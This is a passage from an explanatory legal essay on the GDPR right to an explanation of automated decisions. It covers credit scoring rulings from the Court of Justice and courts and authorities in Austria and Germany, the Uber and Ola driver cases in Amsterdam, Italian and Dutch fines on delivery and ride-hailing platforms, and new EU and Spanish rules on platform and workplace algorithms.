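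The central holding, in paragraphs 58 and 66, is that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must give relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Because of the word "actually", an agency cannot meet this duty by describing how its scoring generally works if it treated this person differently.

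The Court held in paragraph 59 that a controller does not comply by merely sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can a controller argue that the operations are too complex to explain (paragraph 61), so a company with a complicated model has to explain it in terms people can understand.

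The Court said that a complex formula alone is not enough, but it did not forbid providing one. A court might well accept the simple three-part formula in the earlier loan example if it came with the applicant's own figures and the pass mark.

Paragraph 61 also requires, at a minimum, that the person be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the longer version is probably right, because a list of inputs alone could hardly count as an explanation of the procedure applied to them.

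The Court came closest to describing an acceptable explanation in paragraph 62. It said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, or something close to one. The Court offered it as one possibility and left the decision to the Vienna court. It did not say how many changes a controller must report or who chooses them.

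### Whether the explanation is true

The Vienna judges had asked whether CK must be able to check that the agency had based its decision on the information it gave her. They warned that the right would otherwise be worthless, because any controller could give false information (paragraph 29).

In paragraph 63 the Court answered a slightly different question. It dealt only with how she could check the accuracy of her personal data, and pointed to her right to see the data themselves. It did not explain how she could discover that an agency's claim to have weighted everything equally was false.

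Under paragraphs 64 and 65, CK is entitled to see any other profile the agency produced for the phone operator, and if its result differs from the one she received, the agency must explain the difference. But CK could spot the contradiction only because her "very good" score was so hard to reconcile with the refusal. If the agency had sent her a mediocre score and an invented reason, she would have had nothing to compare them with.

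The Court neither adopted nor ruled out the expert's list of other people's scores. The scores are those people's personal data, so they fall under the Court's procedure for protected information, in which an authority or a court examines the material first.

### A letter that fails and a letter that passes

The applicant in the loan example scored 470 points and needed 500. She asks for an explanation, and the lender replies:

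> We assess applications automatically, using income, length of residence and payment history. Each of these can have a positive, negative or neutral effect on your score. Missed payments lower it and a higher income raises it. We cannot say more because our method is a trade secret.

This letter would almost certainly fail because it describes how the lender treats everybody, does not mention her result, and mostly tells her things she could have guessed. The final sentence makes matters worse because the lender decides for itself that its secret outweighs her right.

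A better answer takes up only a little more space:

> Our software refused your application, and no employee looked at it. You scored 470 points, and we lend to people who score 500 or more. Everyone starts with 400. Your income of €28,000 added 140 points, and your one year at your address added 10. The credit agency reported two missed payments, which took away 80. We would have approved you with one missed payment instead of two, with an income of €34,000, or after four years at your address. If a figure is wrong, or there is something else we should know, you can write to us, and an employee who can change the decision will look at your application again.

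This explanation would probably meet the Court's standard. It shows which data the lender used, how they led to her result and what would have changed it. She can also spot the false record of a missed payment. The lender should add what the refusal means for her, for example whether it will affect a later application, because Article 15(1)(h) separately requires information about the significance and consequences of the processing. The Court mentioned the regulators' advice to illustrate the significance and consequences with "real, tangible examples" (paragraph 45), although the Vienna court had not asked about them.

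With a model this simple, the lender cannot give a full explanation, as the good letter does, and keep the formula secret. If the applicant guesses that points rise in proportion, she can work out the whole formula by dividing 140 by 28 and 80 by 2.

### What happens when the controller claims a secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Before 2025, a company could rely on section 4(6) of Austria's data protection law, which as a rule excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

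The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule (paragraph 75). A member state cannot set the outcome in advance, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case. But the right to data protection is not absolute (paragraph 68), so it does not automatically override the secret.

A controller that believes its answer would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the competent court (paragraph 74). The authority's officials have a duty of professional secrecy under the GDPR, so giving them a formula does not make it public.

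The authority or court next weighs the person's interest in understanding the decision against the company's interest in secrecy. The Court took this step from an earlier ruling on personal data used as evidence in court proceedings. Under that ruling, the judge may disclose all or part of the material to the other side, but only as much as that side needs for an effective remedy and a fair trial (paragraph 73). Where possible, the decision-maker should choose a way of informing the person that leaves others' rights intact, and the outcome should not be a refusal of all information (paragraph 72).

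If the lender in the example objected to sending the second letter because it gives away the formula, it would have to show the formula to the authority, which might let it remove the points from the letter. The applicant would then read that the lender counted two missed payments, that these lowered her score the most, and that one fewer would have been enough for approval. She could still find the mistake and contest the refusal. The authority might instead decide that a formula with three inputs is hardly worth protecting and let her see all of it.

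The Court did not specify whether a controller must go to the authority as soon as it withholds something or only once the person has complained. It also gave no separate answer when the Vienna judges asked what rights CK would have if only they saw the secret material. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the Trade Secrets Directive lets a court restrict access to a few people, who must include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers. If a national court followed that model, CK's lawyer could dispute the agency's account of its own formula. If CK and her lawyer are both shut out, the check on that account depends on how closely the judge examines it.

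### What Austrian authorities and courts did next

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to the court in Vienna. No later ruling in the case appears to have been published. By the 2025 judgment, more than five years had passed since she won the order she was trying to enforce.

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body that represents the country's credit agencies. It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an answer must deal with the individual's case. It added that agencies relying on secrecy would have to show it the material they claimed was secret, and that it could fine agencies that failed to inform people or to cooperate.

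In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the judgment to another person's complaint from December 2018, which it had suspended until CK's case was decided. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that its scoring method was secret. The court repeatedly asked the agency for the material it was withholding but never received it. The court rejected the secrecy claim because the agency had not shown which information was a trade secret, and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

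In that case, the agency had told the complainant that it held no specific scores on them. It emerged only during the proceedings that the agency had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018, and that these scores indicated very good creditworthiness.

The fullest account of what an answer must contain is in the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), its decision of 25 September on the agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. In October 2023 a man applied for an electricity and gas contract through an agent. Within a minute the supplier sent a welcome email and then a cancellation because of his credit rating. He said KSV1870 had given him a "RiskIndicator" of 403, on a scale where a higher number is worse. A later letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone with 400 or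 more.

When he asked for the logic, KSV1870 listed the variables it could use in the score and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial because no other effect is possible. The agency had also explained that payment problems count against people and property counts in their favour, which the authority thought anyone would know. The agency had not told him the principles of the method or how different data would have changed the result.

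The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to tell him which of his data it had used and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score. KSV1870 also had to explain how much each input mattered, how each affected the result, and what the score could mean for his contracts. An average person must be able to understand all of this. The wording of the failing letter above comes from KSV1870's answer, and these requirements are a good checklist for the passing letter.

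The supplier had to meet the same requirements, although it had only bought the score. It had referred the man to the agency's information about variables and risk classes, but the authority did not accept this. The authority did not say in its order how the supplier should obtain an explanation of a formula it may never have seen. In practice, the supplier would have to demand one from KSV1870, as datenrecht.ch had said banks should do. The man could then compare the supplier's explanation of the score with the agency's.

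The authority found the supplier's automation lawful because it was necessary for concluding contracts. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would have taken about 18 full-time employees. But a company that is allowed to automate its decisions must still explain them. KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law to rely on, so the authority forbade it to calculate scores about him for such decisions unless he agreed. Both companies could appeal.

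### Explaining a score by leaving things out

LG Bayreuth, the Bavarian court that ruled against SCHUFA in April 2025, required a different kind of explanation, in which SCHUFA had to state what the score would be if each item of data were left out. The court quoted the Court of Justice's standard and found that SCHUFA's earlier answers did not show which data had affected the score, in which direction and how strongly. It also held that SCHUFA's trade secrets did not prevent it from disclosing this information.

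Leaving out one item at a time can hide the effect of similar items. Where this happens, LG Bayreuth required SCHUFA to group those items and give the score without the whole group. Suppose a lender deducts 80 points from anyone who has missed a payment, however many payments they have missed. The applicant has missed two. Without either one her score is still 470, so the lender could truthfully report that neither made any difference, but without both it is 550.

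The method works well for entries that might be false, such as missed payments or debts, but less well for income. If "without her income" means an income of zero, the applicant's score falls to 330, and she learns little about why she was refused. If it means an average income, the result depends on whose average the lender uses. The order does not specify which, so SCHUFA would have to choose.

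### First find the decision

These standards help only people who can show that there was an automated decision about them. Austria's highest administrative court considered this problem in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for his data. The lower court found that he was entitled to information about the logic behind the score, because the score was a decisive factor for the agency's clients in general.

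The VwGH overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about the man, or how it affected him. The possibility that a score had harmed him was not enough. After five years, he still had no right to the explanation. On this reasoning, the complainant with the very good scores might also have lost, unless a company had rejected them or treated them worse because of those scores.

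German judges have taken a similar line. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score* (2025) even suggests how SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, by having its clients promise in their contracts not to base decisions solely on a bad score and always to consider other factors. People would benefit if clients kept that promise, because somebody would look at more than the score. But SCHUFA could use the contract to resist requests for an explanation even if clients ignored it, and the person asking would find it very hard to show how the bank had made its decision.

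SCHUFA recently began a transparency initiative without being ordered to. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, lists the Court of Justice among the reasons, together with criticism of the agency's "black box" scoring and the German government's plans for a new law.

### The "procedural sedative"

In *A Procedural Sedative*, the legal scholar Metikoš (2025) argues that the judgment weakened the right while appearing to strengthen it. Controllers write the explanations and choose their content, and they have an interest in not being held to account. An explanation can therefore calm people without giving them anything they could use to challenge the decision.

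In the loan example, the lender could write only that it would have approved the applicant with an income of €34,000. That would be true, easy to understand and consistent with the suggestion in paragraph 62. The applicant might then accept that she earns too little and never learn about the second missed payment. A careful judge should reject the letter because it doesn't tell the applicant which data the lender used, but a judge would see it only if she complained.

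Metikoš also objects that the Court excluded technical information, such as the formula and the training data, which outsiders would need to assess the system independently. This overstates the ruling a little. A controller cannot meet its duty with a formula alone, but the judgment does not prevent a court from ordering one in addition to a plain account, and the Austrian authority has since demanded the "mathematical and statistical principles". However, the Vienna expert had put the formula on the minimum list and the Court did not endorse it, as companies will certainly point out.

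Metikoš also writes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This is doubtful as a statement of the law, because an agency that describes a calculation it did not perform has not explained the procedure "actually applied". But it is much closer to the truth about what people can enforce. CK, for example, could not check what the agency told her. Checking is even harder with complex models, because different methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same result.

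There is still a good case for short explanations. *Right to explanation*, a post on a blog about AI law, argues that people are best protected by specific information, such as the criteria relevant to their own case or a counterfactual. CK's dispute was over a phone contract worth €10 a month. If the agency had sent her its formula and a year of other people's scores, she would have needed a statistician to read them, whose fee would soon have exceeded the cost of the phone. One sentence saying that her application was refused because of her address or her age would have given her something to dispute immediately.

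A person who wants to contest a refusal needs a few facts about her own case, while an expert checking whether those facts are true needs the formula and the data. Under the secrecy procedure, a judge who receives this material can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. This outside review is a clear improvement on the old Austrian rule and the German ruling of 2014, both of which gave priority to protecting the company's secrets.

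Metikoš expects this review to become an easy way to "delay, delay, delay", because authorities and courts are already overloaded. The Austrian cases support that. The complaint from 2018 took almost six and a half years, partly because the authority missed its own six-month deadline. Even the KSV1870 decision came nearly two years after the refusal, and an appeal would normally suspend it. But stalling carries some risk, as the agency that kept its secrets from the Federal Administrative Court lost because of it.

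Metikoš also points to research showing that people value a fair procedure even when it doesn't change the outcome. This is a reason to explain decisions, but it also means that a company can satisfy people without giving them a better outcome. After the man in the KSV1870 case protested, the agency reviewed his score by hand and improved it. Almost three months after refusing him, the supplier offered him a contract on worse terms. By then he had signed a more expensive one elsewhere. The Datenschutzbehörde found that the supplier had respected his rights to be heard and to contest the decision.

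Metikoš wants to keep the right, and hopes that courts will read the AI Act's separate right to an explanation as requiring simpler models and more access for critical outsiders. The weak point under the GDPR is the controller that never claims secrecy. It sends a short, friendly letter and has no protected material to hand over, so no judge or official compares the letter with the formula unless the applicant complains. The authority can then demand the formula, but a convincing letter makes a complaint less likely.

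## 2020 to 2026: drivers, couriers and job applicants

A company that manages people through an app can let software decide who gets the next job, what it pays and whose account to close. In 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola began asking Dutch courts to make them explain such decisions. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported the claims together with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Most of the drivers worked in Britain and one in Portugal, but both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

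### The district court in March 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases in March 2021, two against Uber and one against Ola. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid, without any employee taking part. The court held that these deductions were solely automated decisions. Ola had to tell the drivers the main criteria and the part each one played, so that they could understand the deductions and check the data.

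The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier ruling that workers had been subject to automated decisions under Article 22. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the judgment showed that courts can apply these provisions in practice, which they had hardly done for decades.

Uber fared better in court after closing several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. As De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains, Uber told the court that its software only detects signs of possible fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigates, and that two of the team's members must agree before the company closes an account. The judges accepted this as meaningful human involvement, so the drivers had no right to learn the logic behind the decisions.

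The court also found no sign that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers affected the drivers significantly. But it ordered Uber to give the drivers the ratings for individual trips, in a form that did not identify the passengers.

According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' organisations objected that the court had wrongly put the burden of proof on workers, who had to show they had been subject to automated decision-making before they could demand transparency about it. This is hard for a driver to show, because she knows that the app has locked her out but can't see what happened in Uber's office beforehand. People challenging SCHUFA's credit scores later met the same obstacle in Munich.

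In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed over alleged fraud, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. The order is weak evidence of how Article 22 works because Uber did not defend the case and nobody tested its account of human review.

### Why the court of appeal rejected Uber's human review

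On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour in all three cases. It took a different view of Uber's fraud team in Kraków, Poland, concluding that the team's work was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The team had never spoken to the drivers or heard their side, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its members had.

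According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no example or figure showing that the review team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

In *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement should include. The rule that two employees must agree had satisfied the district court, but it is little evidence of genuine involvement, because a second employee adds nothing if each spends only a minute confirming a fraud alert. The court of appeal expected Uber to supply evidence of who the reviewers were and what they did. This is fairer than asking the driver for it, since only the company has the training records and case files.

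TaxiPoint reports that Uber told TechCrunch it was disappointed the court had not recognised its "robust processes". Uber added that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Small decisions that add up

The drivers' main difficulty with prices and ride allocation was showing that these decisions affected them significantly, because losing a single ride to someone else rarely matters much. It was easier to show that no human had reviewed the decisions, since a company that processes so many rides cannot have an employee consider each one.

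The court of appeal looked at the system as a whole, reasoning that Uber's pricing applies to every ride and so produces a series of decisions that together determine a driver's income. Suppose the software offers a driver 50p less per ride than it otherwise would. Over 60 rides a week she loses £30, or £1,500 over a 50-week working year. Most people would consider that annual loss significant, even though no single fare would justify a lawsuit.

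The court applied Article 22 to several other processes. A table in *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. It also includes the pay deductions from the 2021 ruling.

| Process | Solely automated decision? | Main reason | What the company had to disclose |
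|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: deactivation for suspected fraud | No in 2021, yes on appeal | Uber could not show that its reviewers had a real influence | The data behind the decision, and the factors and their weights |
| Ola: deductions from pay | Yes in 2021 | No employee took part | The main criteria and the role of each |
| Uber: ride allocation | No in 2021, yes on appeal | Allocation affects how much a driver can earn | How automated decisions and profiling determine who gets work |
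| Uber: pricing | Yes on appeal | Successive fares determine a driver's income | How the system uses drivers' data and profiles |
| Ola: fraud probability scores and earnings profiles | Yes on appeal | Ola used them in automated decisions about work and fares | Meaningful information about how it used them |

Uber and Ola also kept profiles of drivers that included tags describing their performance. TaxiPoint reports that the court ordered the companies to disclose these. A driver can ask for such a tag even if an employee wrote it, because her right to a copy of her data does not depend on Article 22.

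### How much the companies had to explain

Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, studied disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They group the questions raised in these disputes under the scope of the right, the content of an explanation and the balance between the right and other interests. All three came up in the Amsterdam appeal.

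The court drew on the regulators' 2018 guidelines to decide what the companies had to disclose, and it repeated the guidelines' inconsistency. It required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and their weight "on an aggregate level", but it also said the information must be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš (2023) argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Dutch for "explain it to me one more time") that the second requirement calls for an explanation of the actual decision.

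That reading is better because aggregate weights alone would not tell a driver which of her trips had looked fraudulent. The court also ordered access to the personal data behind the deactivations, which a driver could compare with her own records. In 2025 the Court of Justice settled the wider question by requiring controllers to explain the procedure they had actually applied.

The court dismissed one driver's request because Uber had already told the driver enough about why its software had flagged the account. So Uber was able to explain a fraud alert to at least one driver, apparently without undermining its fraud detection.

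Both companies had cited trade secrets to justify withholding information. Dutch law allows a controller to refuse access where this is necessary and proportionate to protect others' rights. According to Metikoš, the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because disclosing only part of the information would protect the companies well enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* states a stronger rule, that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to an explanation. The court's reasoning allows more secrecy than that, since the companies can choose what to leave out as long as the drivers can understand the rest.

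The format of the answers was also in dispute. Uber had sent drivers general descriptions of their data in PDF files. The right to take one's data to another company requires a structured, machine-readable format. WageIndicator notes in its summary of the case about matching and pricing that a PDF does not qualify. The court gave Uber one month to comply.

Metikoš is more critical of the ruling on scope. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. The Amsterdam judges admitted that the Dutch text could also cover decisions that are only partly automated, but they thought the English and French versions ruled this out. Metikoš replies that those versions are just as ambiguous. He also cites a 2020 case in which Austria's data protection authority granted a request for information about the logic behind a decision that was not solely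 automated.

Under the Dutch interpretation, the drivers would have had no right to learn how the software had selected them for investigation if a person had carefully reviewed their cases. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach, because software can play a crucial part in a human decision. An employee who reads a fraud report before hearing from the driver has already seen one side of the case.

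### €4,000 a day for not explaining

Uber's next answer did not satisfy the drivers either, and they returned to the district court. On 5 October 2023 Judge Dudok van Heel ruled that Uber had not complied with the appeal judgment in the case of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber owed penalties of €4,000 a day, which had reached €584,000.

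Uber had sent more information about its human review, which the court of appeal had dismissed as symbolic, but had told the drivers nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic that led the software to flag them. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, but the judge did not let it reopen that argument, which had failed on appeal.

The judge suspected that Uber might be withholding information deliberately because it did not want to give "an insight into its business and revenue model". She declined to cap the penalties because she thought a growing amount could persuade Uber to comply.

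This is an unusually strong remedy for people who only want an explanation, because the penalties go to the drivers, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the state. But the two drivers needed a lawsuit, an appeal and a second lawsuit to get it, with the support of a union and a specialist lawyer. By then Uber had kept them locked out of their accounts for at least three years.

Worker Info Exchange's international foundation has since moved from seeking explanations to challenging the decisions themselves. In a collective claim set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it argues that Uber breaks the prohibition in Article 22 each time its system sets a driver's fee or allocates a ride without human involvement, and that none of the exceptions applies. Uber could answer that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers, because passengers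 would not wait while an employee chose a car. The Austrian authority accepted a similar argument from the energy supplier in the KSV1870 case. The argument is stronger for matching a passenger with a car than for setting different pay for similar trips.

### Italy's fines on Foodinho and Deliveroo

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated food delivery companies itself, so couriers did not have to prove how the software worked. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored each courier partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so those with low scores had to choose from the shifts that were left.

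The Garante found that Foodinho had not adequately told its couriers how this system worked and had not ensured that its results were accurate. The company also had no procedure for providing the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Garante ordered Foodinho to check that its data were accurate and relevant and to prevent discriminatory use of the feedback.

A month later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. Deliveroo had not been open enough about the algorithms it used to assign orders and book shifts, and it too lacked the safeguards for automated decisions. The Garante also objected to how much data the company collected about its roughly 8,000 couriers, including their location every few seconds.

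These fines covered many violations, such as keeping data too long and failing to assess risks in advance, so the amount for a missing explanation alone cannot be worked out from them. The Garante considered early access to shifts important enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply, which means a courier can be subject to such a decision without losing an account. The Amsterdam court reached a similar conclusion about rides and prices two years later.

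In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It had opened the investigation after press reports about a courier who died in a road accident during a delivery. Foodinho had then deactivated his account with a standard automatic message, which evidently said little about the reason. The Garante ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

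### The €825 million fine on Uber

The case that led to the largest penalty under Article 22 also began with drivers who wanted information. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers. There were 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Board brings together the EU's national authorities and replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the case.

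On 17 August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The regulator based the amount on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's was about 1.85%.

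*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, sets out which decisions counted as automated. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, for instance when a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. They also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, so its case was simpler than the one before the court of appeal, which had to judge whether employees' involvement was meaningful.

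The French authority's list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, which the court of appeal had treated as automated. Uber maintains that it never permanently deactivated drivers for fraud without human review.

Uber has appealed the decision, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

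The number helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers only one year out of about four and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. Even a brief suspension immediately stops a driver's income from the app. But if Uber can prove that an employee approved each of the 126 permanent deactivations, it will disprove a central finding. The authority says Uber has ended the violations, so the appeal will mostly concern past conduct and money.

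### Punished for automating or for not explaining?

The 2026 decision found that Uber violated Article 22 by automating the deactivations and Article 13 by telling drivers too little in advance about the automation. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* also reports the failure to inform drivers as a separate violation. Rijo points out that the published summary does not divide the €824,990,000 fine between the two violations, so nobody outside the case can say how much of it is for failing to inform drivers.

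The same French complaint led to two earlier fines, which help to separate the issues.

| Date of decision | Fine | What the authority punished |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Poor information for drivers, including poor answers to their access requests |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States |
| 17 August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Automated deactivations and too little advance information about them |

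Only the smallest of the three is wholly about information. In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected that Uber answered access requests in a form that was not easily accessible. Uber also offered the notes explaining the data only in English, although the complaint came from drivers in France. Both practices breached Article 12(1), which governs how clearly a company communicates.

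According to the published accounts, none of the three fines was for refusing to tell a particular driver why the software had deactivated her. The board's summary of the 2026 decision cites Article 13 but not Article 15(1)(h), which covers individual results. Companies will therefore learn from the 2026 fine that they should put a person in charge of deactivations, but much less about what that person has to tell the driver.

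The drivers receive nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them request data about Uber's decisions, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

### Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive

The EU has since given platform workers a right to reasons for a decision, whether or not an employee took part in making it. The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive on 9 December 2021, partly to make automated monitoring and decision-making more transparent, fair and accountable, according to the Council of the EU's *Voorstel voor een Richtlijn van het Europees Parlement en de Raad*. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024 as Directive 2024/2831.

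Article 11 lets people who work through a platform obtain an explanation of any decision "taken or supported by" an automated decision-making system. The platform may give it orally or in writing, but must do so without undue delay and in plain language. It must also name a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision with the worker.

If a platform restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account, refuses to pay for work or makes a similarly harmful decision, it must send the worker written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. American lenders have a comparable duty when they refuse credit, though they have 30 days.

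The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing or discontinuing the system. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

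Suppose a courier's average rating falls from 4.7 to 4.4, the software recommends closing her account, and an employee reads the file and agrees. Under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, she has no right to information about the logic involved if the employee's review was genuine. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive still entitles her to written reasons, because the software supported the decision. If her rating fell because customers blamed her for a restaurant's delays, she can say so and expect a reasoned reply within two weeks.

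The directive also covers self-employed workers, which matters because platforms often deny that their couriers are employees. Article 11 does not say whether reasons such as "low customer ratings" are enough or whether the platform must also give the rating, the threshold and the complaints behind them. A worker could use the review to get more detail, since repeating "low customer ratings" would hardly be a precise reply.

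Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It is too early for a reliable count of those that met the deadline. Governments notify the Commission of their laws, but the Commission must then check whether these cover the whole directive. Because a directive binds governments, a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country has passed its own law. Until then she can rely on the GDPR and, in some countries, national labour law.

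### Spain's decree on workplace algorithms

Spain has extended a duty of this kind to ordinary employers. Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, requires a company that uses algorithmic or automated decision-making systems to tell each employee so in writing. If the systems contribute to decisions about hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work, dismissal or other working conditions, the company must also explain their guidelines, criteria and operating rules. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes the requirements, drawing on a legal briefing.

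New employees must receive the information before they start. Existing employees who do not have it can ask for it, and the company must answer within 30 working days. The company must also report any relevant change by the day it takes effect. It may cover some other terms of employment by referring to a law or a collective agreement, but it must describe its algorithms in concrete terms. The decree generally applies to employment lasting more than four weeks.

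Like the Platform Work Directive, the decree covers software that only contributes to a decision. It implements part of a different EU law, a 2019 directive on transparent working conditions, and requires an explanation of how the software works in general rather than why it led to a particular decision. For example, a warehouse worker would learn that the software allocates shifts by speed and attendance, but not why she got four night shifts in a row. To find that out, she would have to rely on the GDPR, which still applies alongside the decree, unless her employer chose to tell her.

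The rules would still help a worker recognise a decision worth asking about. The teachers in Houston could challenge their performance scores partly because they knew the scores existed. A worker who has read that software ranks workers by attendance can ask whether it counted her sick leave.

The decree does not help someone who was rejected for the warehouse job, because the duty arises only when an employment relationship is about to begin.

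### Job applicants who never find out

Recital 71 mentions both online credit and online recruitment, but most of the case law is about credit. There are few rulings on recruitment, partly because job applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

An Uber driver learns of a decision against her when the app stops working, and she can compare her experience with that of thousands of other drivers. A job applicant receives a standard email or nothing. She can't tell whether a recruiter read her application and preferred somebody else, software filtered it out, or the company cancelled the vacancy. The GDPR does not require a rejection to mention software. The employer should have told her about any solely automated decision when she applied, though a general notice is enough, and an employer that believes its recruiters are involved in the decision may leave this out.

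Some applicants guess from the timing of a rejection that software made the decision. Derek Mobley, an American who sued the recruitment software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. A rejection that arrives during working hours may also be automated, because software can delay the email.

Employers can also point to a recruiter who took part in the selection. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications. She uses her own judgement and may well reject the software's first choice, but she never opens the other 360. There is meaningful human involvement in the decisions on the 40, while the other 360 applicants receive a solely automated decision, even though all 400 get the same email. If the court in Amsterdam judged this case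 by the standard it applied to Uber, the employer would have to show that somebody could have noticed an applicant ranked 200th and prevented the rejection.

Suppose the software misread the dates on one woman's CV and recorded a two-year gap in her employment, which put her in 55th place. Like the loan applicant whose data wrongly showed a missed payment, she would need both a copy of her data and an explanation to find out what went wrong. She would not ask for either if she believed that a recruiter had read her CV and found 40 better ones.

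A job applicant who asks for an explanation may not know which company to write to, because the employer, the software vendor and a job site or agency may each hold some of her data. A vendor that is only a processor can leave the employer to answer her.

The regulators' 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to draw up a shortlist automatically, under the exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. The usual safeguards apply, but they may come too late for an applicant. The employer has a month to answer her request and may have filled the vacancy by then, whereas a lender that finds a mistake can still make the loan. A rejected applicant therefore has little reason to sue over a single job, unless she can claim damages or expects to meet the same software when she applies elsewhere.

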